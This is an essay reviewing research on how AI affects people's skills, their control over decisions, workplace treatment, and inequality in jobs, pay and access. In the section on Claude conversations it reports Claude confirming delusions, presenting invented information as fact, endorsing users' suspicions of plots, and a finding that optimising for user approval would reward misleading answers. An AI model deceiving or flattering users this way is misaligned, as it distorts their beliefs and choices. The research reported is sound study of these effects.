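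FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that correct answers to supervised word problems fell from about 80 per cent to about 60. The statistical estimate is much smaller. It is a fall of a quarter in the odds of a correct answer, which would take them from four to one (80 per cent correct) to three to one (75 per cent). FutureEd seems to have taken its figures from a chart of yearly averages. The estimate is the safer guide because it allows for differences between questions, but it is imprecise. Starting from 80 per cent, the true fall could be anything from less than one percentage point to about eleven.

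Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see who used AI or follow individual students from practice to test. They compared students who took the test in 2025 with different students who took it a few years earlier. A student who had a chatbot do the practice may never have learned to solve word problems, so the results are better evidence of never-skilling than of deskilling. They also cover only people about to start college in one country. They support the worry that the losses in short classroom trials also occur in ordinary study, but a fall of around five points in one kind of problem is much smaller than a loss of intelligence across a population.

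### The data that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it, in random order. Changes in patients and workload would then affect both groups at once. But if AI does lasting harm, doctors who start with it will carry that harm into the months without it. It would be simpler to choose at random which doctors get AI for a year, and to test all the doctors without it every three months. The doctors with AI would then give it up for a month and take the test again. If their scores had dropped during the year, a quick recovery would probably mean that their habits had changed, and no recovery would mean that they had lost a skill.

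Such a trial would need about 41 doctors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent, if each doctor did 50 unaided examinations and differences between doctors accounted for 3 per cent of the variation. The Polish study had 19 doctors in total. The doctors could also look for known growths in the same recorded examinations. This would remove differences between patients, but it wouldn't test how carefully each doctor moves the camera.

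Companies could learn a lot without a formal trial. Any firm whose staff use AI every day can compare their work during outages with their work before they had the tool, as Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did. It could also switch the tool off for randomly chosen half-days and check the quality of the work as well as its speed. The accounting firm would have discovered its problem years earlier if it had done this.

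A survey every ten years is too slow for tracking skill across whole populations. A country could give all its eighteen-year-olds the same supervised test every year and record how much each of them uses AI. Researchers could then compare siblings who turned eighteen before and after the end of 2022, as Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers. Because the pandemic disrupted the schooling of the same young people, researchers would also need to separate skills that chatbots can easily replace from those they can't. If scores fell faster than before only in the replaceable skills, and fell most in the families and districts that used AI most, AI would be the most likely cause. If all the scores kept falling at the old rate, the critics would need to find a cause that was already present in the 1990s.

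## Do people keep command of their own decisions?

A person can keep all their skills and still let a chatbot make their decisions, even about whom to marry. Tests of unassisted performance would not detect this, because the person could still decide well alone. Researchers have looked for this reliance in records of what people ask AI to do, and in experiments where the AI gives bad advice. Evidence about dehumanisation has to come from elsewhere, because dehumanisation concerns how people see and treat one another.

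### What people ask Claude to decide

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published in January 2026. Sharma and one of the others worked at Anthropic. The study examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week of December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Suppose a developer wants to clear a forest near a woman's home. An AI might falsely convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, or talk her into caring less about wildlife. Or she might be short of time and send the council a letter the AI wrote that doesn't express her view.

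A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. By their definition, even an excellent doctor has this potential, because patients have to rely on what the doctor tells them. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

Severe cases were rare. Claude did something like confirm a delusion or present invented information as fact in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of problem, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some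 users repeatedly asked Claude what to text someone they were attracted to, and it supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In about 720 conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 270 they had done something that didn't reflect their values. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude said afterwards, "it wasn't me".

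Rates this low are hard to measure. If the Claude model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, its errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases involving false beliefs. Its ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would come that close on every case that wasn't severe. The figures for actual harm could also be too low, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell it so. There is also no comparison with life before chatbots. For example, nobody knows how often friends tell each other that a boyfriend is toxic and has to go.

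To see whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations classed as moderate or severe became more common, especially from about June 2025, though they stayed below 10 per cent. They also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't be the whole explanation. The rise followed Anthropic's release of new models, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Another possibility is that as Claude improved, fewer people gave a thumbs down for simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

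Users gave more thumbs up than usual to conversations where the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe, and also to those where they had apparently come to believe something false. They gave far fewer where they had acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. A company that trained its AI only to please users would therefore tend to reward it for misleading them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that score Claude's answers during training, and found that it neither discouraged disempowering answers nor encouraged them much. Some users may also have sincerely wanted someone else to choose, in which case they lost no agency by handing over the decision.

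### When the AI is wrong

Experiments can show more directly whether people check what AI tells them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two-thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

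They later repeated the experiment with 450 people online. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right.

| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Later experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Later experiment, bonus and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

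In the first experiment, people consulted ChatGPT on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. But most people get these puzzles wrong even without ChatGPT. Assuming that having it available made no difference to people who didn't consult it, its wrong answers led people to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right in about 27 of every 100 such consultations. Most of the others who followed it would probably have made a mistake on their own.

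Participants also had good reason to trust ChatGPT, since nobody had told them about the sabotage. Its right answers raised scores by 25 points and its wrong ones lowered them by 14, so even an AI that was right only 40 per cent of the time would have helped on average. The confidence results are more worrying. People with access to ChatGPT rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, although it was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers, which suggests that they couldn't tell when it was failing and so had no reason to stop using it.

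Bonuses and feedback raised the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected from 20 to 42 per cent. But wrong answers from the AI still lowered their scores by 19 points, compared with 12 for people without bonuses or feedback. The drop was larger because people with bonuses and feedback did much better without AI, so they had more correct answers to lose. The scores without AI are less certain in this experiment, because each person did only one puzzle that way. In a separate experiment with a 30-second limit per puzzle, regular users of the AI got 71 per cent right when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong.

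Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. These experiments, which used seven puzzles, can't establish that. Everyone in them also had the same aim, to solve the puzzle, so we can learn from the results how well people pursue an aim with AI, but very little about whether AI changes their aims. The conversations about relationships that Sharma and colleagues examined are better evidence on that question.

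### People who gain independence

AI makes it possible for some people to act on their own decisions. Casey Harrell, an American with motor neurone disease, could no longer speak clearly enough for most people to understand him. In 2023 surgeons placed electrodes in his brain, and AI turned the signals into words as he tried to say them. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that the system got 97.5 per cent of the words right, and that Harrell had used it to talk for more than 248 hours. Harrell is one patient in a research trial, but he could hardly have had those conversations without the system.

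Many more people use AI to replace sight. A blind person can photograph a bank statement and have a chatbot read it out, instead of showing it to a neighbour. Rudaiba Adnin and Maitraye Das interviewed 19 blind users in 2024 and found that the users had to work around the tools' mistakes and often misunderstood how the tools worked. Someone who can't see the statement will also find it hard to notice an error. Blind people may still be freer than before, when they often had to rely on whoever was nearby.

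AI can also improve people's own judgement. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AI beat the best human players in 2016. Players study with AI but have to choose their moves alone during a game. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before, so they were doing more than memorising the AI's moves.

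In a study by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), 2,190 Americans talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and was still lower two months later. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude instead confirmed some users' suspicions that people were plotting against them. An AI this persuasive can make people's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on how its makers have built it.

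### Do humanlike machines make people seem less human?

One worry about dehumanisation is that machines which seem human will make actual humans seem more like machines.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, showed 195 people a video of a robot either dancing or running an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were then more willing to feed factory workers on meal-replacement shakes, house them in tiny capsule rooms and track their movements with wristbands. The difference in willingness was 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.38 standard deviations. Kim and McGill think that people see a robot with apparent feelings as closer to human but still less than fully human, and that this leads them to see humans in general as slightly less human too.

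In another of their experiments, 280 people read an article saying either that AI could really respond to emotions or that it couldn't. They then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose which gift card they would like if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally skilled AI, 65 per cent chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Those who had read about emotionally skilled AI also rated an ordinary stranger lower on a scale from mindless object to fully developed human, at 78 instead of 83. But their article was also more flattering to technology in general, which may have made them like Amazon more.

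Intelligence alone did not have this effect. Among 651 people, those who read about an AI therapist dehumanised others slightly more, by about 0.2 standard deviations, than those who read about an AI that diagnosed diseases. The diagnostic AI made no difference compared with simple survey software. In an experiment with 451 people, the effect reversed when Kim and McGill said that the robot had X-ray and infrared vision. People who saw this robot dance dehumanised others less than people who saw it run the course, perhaps because it now seemed too different to compare with a person. If extreme intelligence has the same effect as superhuman vision, a superintelligence might make people seem more human by contrast. But people may well talk to it through a friendly, human-sounding voice, which could make it seem less different from us.

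Kim and McGill registered their plans for all these experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. But the effects are small, several only just reach statistical significance, and all appeared within minutes of participants watching a video or reading an article. No outside team appears to have published an attempt to replicate them. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people who saw more human qualities in objects also tended to dehumanise other people more. This is a correlation, so something else about these people could explain both tendencies.

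Psychologists also disagree about whether their questionnaires measure dehumanisation. People who deny that criminals have traits such as refinement and rationality tend to want harsher punishments for them. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) reproduced this finding in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*. They concluded from six studies that people punish criminals harshly because they think badly of them, not because they see them as less human. Vaes argues in *Dehumanization after all* that dehumanisation is distinct from dislike.

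This matters for Kim and McGill's results because they ask in their questionnaire whether people are superficial, unsophisticated or cold, which are also ordinary insults. In the experiment with the shakes and capsule rooms, the people who saw the robot dance liked humans in general no less than the others did. That supports their case, but Kim and McGill didn't use the dehumanisation questionnaire in that experiment.

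### Working under an algorithm

Many people already work for companies that use software to assign tasks or judge performance. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* distinguishes feeling like an interchangeable part from disliking one's job. A well-paid driver might enjoy the work and still feel interchangeable.

In *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, Granulo and Caprioli (2024) report five studies with 3,153 people in total. They found that people managed by algorithms want to help others less, and they attribute this to seeing others more as objects. TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024) describes a field experiment in which about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans, guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person. When later asked to advise others on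 the task, the workers managed by the algorithm gave about 20 per cent less advice, and their advice was worse. Their slogans were as good as those of the other group, so a company that measured only output would have missed this effect.

The effect depends on what the algorithm does. In another experiment with imagined workplaces, people became less willing to help when an algorithm helped to evaluate performance, but not when it helped to plan schedules. This fits a review of research on algorithmic management, *Taylorism on steroids or enabling autonomy?*, which concludes that problems seem to arise when companies treat workers like robots and ignore their human needs. A company can use software to send the nearest driver to a passenger without doing either.

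People also change how they present themselves. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, job applicants who know that AI will assess them stress their analytical side and play down emotion and intuition. Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2026), whose *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* draws on more than 13,000 participants, warn that employers may overlook people whose strengths are empathy or creativity. The applicants are acting more like machines, but mostly because they think it will get them the job, and applicants have always tried to guess what an interviewer wants.

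### Why feeling in control is weak evidence

Surveys show that many people fear what AI will do to them. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 53 per cent thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and 16 per cent thought it would make them better. Half expected it to damage people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent expected it to help. In an earlier Pew survey, nearly six in ten said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. These surveys measure what people worry about, but people can be wrong about how much control they have.

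Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, show that such feelings can mislead. They paid 382 players of the computer game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round a manager rated the player's skill, and the rating decided the pay. Human managers paid 29 cents a round on average, while an AI that followed fixed rules paid 18. Based on how they had rated themselves beforehand, the players should have expected about 28. Yet those managed by the AI felt as fairly treated and as motivated as those managed by humans.

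Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine. But workers under a second AI, which paid only 11 cents, did feel less fairly treated and lost motivation. The players also couldn't talk to one another, whereas real employees would soon compare pay. Even so, only asking the workers under the first AI how they felt would not have revealed a pay cut of nearly 40 per cent.

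People can even be mistaken about what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected one and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. If an AI adviser gradually changed someone's mind, that person might defend the new view just as sincerely.

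A better test would compare what people do with what they wanted beforehand. Researchers could ask people who are choosing a pension or a flat to write down what matters to them, then randomly assign each person an AI adviser that secretly favours either a cheap option or an expensive one. If the choices followed the adviser more than the written aims, people would have lost some control, however satisfied they felt. The researchers would have to tell participants about the bias before anyone signed a contract.

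### Influence over institutions

Even that test would give no evidence about gradual disempowerment, because no study of individual users can measure what citizens as a group can still change. Everyone in a town might write their own sincere letters to the council. If software answers the letters and policy stays the same whatever people write, the townspeople have lost influence without handing over any decisions.

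Researchers could instead measure the time from the first complaints about an automated system to its correction, as one indicator of how much influence people have. Governments could record this for every automated system they use. From 2016, for example, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude automated calculation, without any AI, to demand money from people who had claimed benefits. People complained early on that the debts were wrong, but the government did not concede in court that the method was unlawful until November 2019. In 2020 it promised refunds on about 470,000 debts.

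The share of appeals that succeed would be useful too, but a low figure could mean either that the system makes few mistakes or that reviewers dismiss valid appeals. To tell these apart, an independent panel could re-examine a random sample of decisions and count how many of the wrong ones had been corrected. Auditors could also insert known errors into the AI recommendations that officials receive and count how many they reject, to see whether officials exercise real oversight or approve nearly everything.

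Researchers can measure the public's influence over policy by comparing what people want with what governments then do. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made this comparison in 2014 for 1,779 policy questions in the United States, and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the preferences of the rich and of interest groups were taken into account. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, which makes it hard to say whose preferences shaped the outcome. If Gilens and Page are even partly right, people had limited influence long before ChatGPT, so a low figure today wouldn't show that AI had reduced it. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison every few years and see whether influence falls fastest in the countries and departments where AI has replaced the most staff.

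## Does AI narrow or widen the gaps between people?

People with the same vote and the same legal rights can still differ greatly in ability, pay and access to AI, and AI can narrow one of these gaps while widening another. The gap in ability is the difference in how well people do a task, with or without AI. The gap in pay depends partly on whether anybody hires them. The gap in access covers whether people can use AI at all and how good a system they get. For example, a chatbot that lets a clerk draft contracts as well as a solicitor narrows the gap in ability. But if the firm then dismisses the clerk because the solicitor can use the chatbot too, the gap in pay widens.

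### Weak performers often gain most

In the best-known early study, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time on average, and the quality of their work rose by 18 per cent. The weaker writers improved most, so the gap between good and bad writers shrank.

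*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* extends this to people with very different amounts of schooling. In late 2025, 1,174 Argentines received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources, diagnose the problem and write a reply. Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, both groups did much better and the gap fell to 0.14.

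That gap is in what people produce with AI. In a second test, without the assistant, participants had to explain the cause of the problem and recall facts about it, and the better-educated AI users scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the others. People who relied heavily on the assistant produced good replies whether or not they put in much effort, but they did much better on the second test only if they had worked hard. AI can therefore make two people's work look almost equal even when one of them understands it better.

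A trial with small businesses in Kenya found nearly the reverse. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 entrepreneurs and gave a random group of them an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. The final version of the paper reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But the adviser made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10 per cent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. If the two groups were about the same size, these effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

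The weak and strong owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that weak owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more. A car wash that cuts its prices without attracting more cars earns less. Strong owners picked advice that suited their business, such as switching to a better detergent or finding another source of power during blackouts.

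*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers an explanation for both kinds of result. AI narrows the gap when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or when its answers are reliably good, because people can then do well just by accepting them. It widens the gap when users have to decide which answers to accept. The support agents whom Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied had an assistant trained on the best agents' conversations, so a beginner who copied it was usually copying an expert. The Kenyan owners who most needed advice were the worst at telling good advice from bad.

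An experiment with 758 management consultants fits this explanation well. On tasks that AI could do, using it improved weaker consultants' work by about 43 per cent and stronger consultants' work by 17 per cent. On a task that AI couldn't do reliably, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants studied a technical subject alone, using either a language model or traditional materials. How much they gained from the model depended on how well they could question it and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Those who were worst at this gained little or even did worse. So AI may sometimes create a new gap, with different people ahead, instead of widening an old one. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made their results more even.

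If the explanation is right, better AI could remove much of the problem. GPT-4 had only the information the Kenyan owners gave it, whereas a current system could read a shop's accounts before suggesting a price cut. But people may also ask a better system about harder decisions, where bad advice is hardest to recognise. Researchers could test the explanation by giving some owners a single recommendation and others a list of ten. If it is right, the gap between weak and strong owners should be wider among those given the list.

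### Fewer posts for beginners

A narrower gap in ability need not lead to a narrower gap in pay. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that the effect on pay depends largely on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and its pay may fall. If it takes over the simple ones, employers need fewer people, but those who remain may earn more.

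The main evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in 2025 and revised this August. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent.

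Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, so the gap in pay is mainly between the young people who get these jobs and those who don't. The falls in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, which is what we would expect if AI were the cause. Brynjolfsson told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that language models learn from written knowledge, which overlaps a lot with what new graduates know.

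But employers had other reasons to hire fewer beginners. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, dispute the AI explanation partly because hiring in exposed occupations was already falling before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. In their data, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for interest rates doesn't change that figure. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked. However, their measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

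In these data, adjusting for remote work, which can make beginners harder to train, reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to nine. This could mean that something besides AI has hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at the things universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

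A bigger reason for doubt is that the pattern is much weaker in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by 13 points in ADP's payroll sample but by only two in the American Community Survey, and those two points could be chance. ADP's sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

Government records support the payroll figures more closely. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed industries in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. But hiring fell immediately after the release, when few firms used ChatGPT and it still made frequent mistakes, so it is doubtful that AI was already replacing beginners' work. SIEPR's *What is really happening to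 jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, notes that with extra adjustments the fall in the payroll data becomes notable only in 2024, when AI was more capable. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the recent decline than of the initial fall.

The best and newest evidence against an effect comes from Fairlie and Wu (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* reports unemployment among new American graduates in June, July and August 2026, the months when they look for work. Their unemployment was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking did not change this.

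Both findings can be right, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a café still counts as employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss in more exposed ones, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only 2 per cent. AI may well be keeping some young people from the careers they trained for, but it would be wrong to say that it has put a generation out of work.

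### From a gap in pay to a gap in expertise

Young people usually recover from a bad start to their careers. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned about 9 per cent less at first, but the loss faded within about ten years. They could catch up because recessions end and firms start hiring again. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI does their work, an economic recovery won't bring those jobs back.

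Suppose a city's law firms used to hire 100 trainees a year and now hire 81, and that it takes ten years to become an expert. Nobody notices a shortage at first, because the existing experts are still there. After ten years, 19 fewer people each year are ready to take over the difficult cases, and those who are ready can charge more. The people the firms turned away are now in their mid-thirties with no experience. They missed out first on a salary and then on the skill, which is a form of never-skilling.

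There is a hint of this in the payroll data, where employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and mentors and can't easily learn from a book. Those who already have such knowledge seem to be doing well, but most people would acquire it in a junior post. Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues, who found that AI had slowed the hiring of the youngest workers in Sweden, warn in ProMarket that the next generation may have less chance to build skills and professional networks.

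Firms may foresee the shortage and still not prevent it. A firm that pays to train a beginner can lose her to a competitor that pays nothing, so each firm would prefer the others to do the training. Governments could subsidise junior posts, as many already do with apprenticeships. AI might also shorten the training, as it seems to have done for support agents. But support agents get far more repetition than a lawyer, who may wait years for a second case of the same kind.

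Some people who can't find a junior post may start a business instead. AI seems to make that easier, but so far there is less evidence that the newcomers catch up. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), which uses records of 12.8 million new Chinese firms, found that more firms opened after ChatGPT's release, and that small and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase. The effect was concentrated in regions that already had many people with AI skills, so places that were behind gained less. According to *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), many of the new solo ventures are short-lived and involve little commitment, and teams still make the best products.

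### Who has AI, and which AI

Microsoft (2026) uses anonymised data on its own products, adjusted for differences in the devices people use, to estimate the share of working-age people who use generative AI. In the first half of 2025, the share was 22.9 per cent in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 13.1 per cent in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026, it had risen to 28.8 per cent in the North and 16.2 per cent in the South, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), which cited Microsoft's latest release. The share was 33 per cent in the United States and 70 per cent in the United Arab Emirates.

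Microsoft calls this a widening divide, and the difference did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But the gap barely changed in relative terms, since people in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start and 1.78 times at the end. At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would need about four years to reach the level the North has now. These are estimates by a company that sells AI. Our World in Data notes in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

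Some of the barriers to using AI have little to do with AI itself. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it, such as electricity or an internet connection. Use is also lower than income alone would predict in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages that AI has had little text to learn from. The language barrier can fall quickly. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models getting better at Asian languages.

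*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) also shows a widening gap in use between countries. Adjusted for population, the 20 countries that use Claude most accounted for 48 per cent of use in February, up from 45 per cent. Within the United States, the gap between states is narrowing. The top five states' share fell from 30 to 24 per cent in six months, and at the current rate all states would use Claude about equally in five to nine years. The global figures for ChatGPT are more encouraging. OpenAI reported in 2025 that use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, although from a much lower base.

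Independent surveys show a large gap in AI use by education. A Pew Research Center survey in early 2025 found that about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 per cent of Americans who had gone no further than high school. The Argentine experiment suggests that the less-educated group has the most to gain on many tasks. AI can therefore narrow the gap in ability between the two groups when both use it in a trial, but widen it in the country at large if only better-educated people use AI outside the trial.

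Access also includes the quality of the system people can use. Anthropic's paying customers can choose any type of model it offers, and in February they used Opus, then its most capable type, for about half of their conversations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's basic subscriptions have each cost about $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is around 0.3 per cent of economic output per person in the United States and at least 40 per cent in Malawi.

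AI capabilities that are expensive one year are often free the next. OpenAI began charging for GPT-4 in March 2023 and gave free users a comparable model, with limits, in May 2024. That fourteen-month delay matters little to someone who wants to understand a letter from the hospital, but it matters more when people compete, because a job applicant using last year's model may lose to one using this year's.

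People who start later may also use AI less well. Among people doing the same kinds of task, those who had started using Claude at least six months earlier had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users. The longer-term users may have learned from experience, but people who got little out of Claude had probably stopped using it by then, which would produce the same difference. The success ratings also came from Claude itself.

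### What would count for each side

| Gap | Direction so far | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability with AI, when its answers are reliable | Narrowing | Strong: several randomised trials |
| Ability with AI, when users must choose among its advice | Widening in some settings | Moderate: one field trial and some weaker studies |
| Pay, between young people who get a post in an exposed job and those who don't | Probably widening in the United States | Moderate that it is happening, weak that AI is the cause |
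| Access, between countries | Wider in points, steady as a ratio | Moderate: mostly companies' own data |
| Access, between free and paid users | Unknown | Weak: prices and usage, but little on results |

The most useful test of how AI affects gaps between people of different ability would be to repeat the Kenyan trial with a current system that can see each firm's accounts. The defenders expect AI to give everyone an expert adviser, so they should predict that struggling owners will gain at least as much as successful ones. If struggling owners lose money again despite having a far better adviser, the critics will have good evidence that AI rewards people who already have judgement.

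Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) now publishes the payroll figures on a dashboard. A shortfall that keeps growing would favour the critics only if it also appears in national records, is largest at firms that have adopted AI, and began there when they adopted it. The claim about lasting expertise will take longer to test. People who were 23 in 2024 will turn 30 in 2031, and economists can then compare their jobs and earnings with those of people who turned 30 before ChatGPT. If the younger group has caught up, as the Canadians did after recessions, the defenders will be right that this was only a difficult start.

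The ratio between North and South is a better measure of unequal access than the difference in percentage points, which nearly always grows while a new technology is spreading. If the ratio is still near 1.8 in 2030, the claim that AI spreads ability to everyone will have failed for much of the world. To learn how much paid access helps, researchers could give the best subscription for a year to a random half of a few thousand job seekers, then compare how many in each half find work and what they earn.

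AI could also narrow the gaps between workers by making their skills worth little. If AI did nearly all work better than any person, a brilliant lawyer and a bad one would produce equally good contracts and earn equally little from their skill, so their incomes would depend on what they owned.

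## Would ownership and control gather in a few hands?

Most people own very little that pays them an income. Milanović's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (Social Europe, 2025) reports surveys from advanced and middle-income countries in which 77 per cent of households received either no cash income from capital or only about $100 per person a year. The figure was almost 60 per cent in the United States and about half even in Norway. If AI increases the share of a country's income that goes to owners of capital, most households will receive a smaller share unless the government steps in. A small group could also control AI without owning much of it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

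### How easily machines replace workers

Economists write K for the amount of capital and L for the amount of labour. They write s for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative prices change. If s is 2 and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20 per cent more machinery per worker. In the standard model with a constant s:

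capital income / labour income = constant × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

Suppose capital receives 40 per cent of income and labour 60, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's is 0.67, and K/L then rises fourfold. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.17 and capital's share to about 14 per cent. If s is 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio doubles to 1.33 and capital's share rises to about 57 per cent. With s still at 2, a hundredfold rise in K/L would take capital's share to about 87 per cent.

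The results differ so much because they depend on how far extra machines can do the workers' part. When s is below 1, there are soon too few people to work the extra machines, so each machine brings in much less income and each worker earns more. A joiner with two hands, for example, has little use for a fourth hammer. When s is above 1, the extra machines can do much of the workers' part too, so they keep bringing in income.

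The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that s had been above 1 for centuries, so wealth tended to pile up until a war or some other shock destroyed it. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Their *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates of s, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect this to change once AI and robots can do every kind of work.

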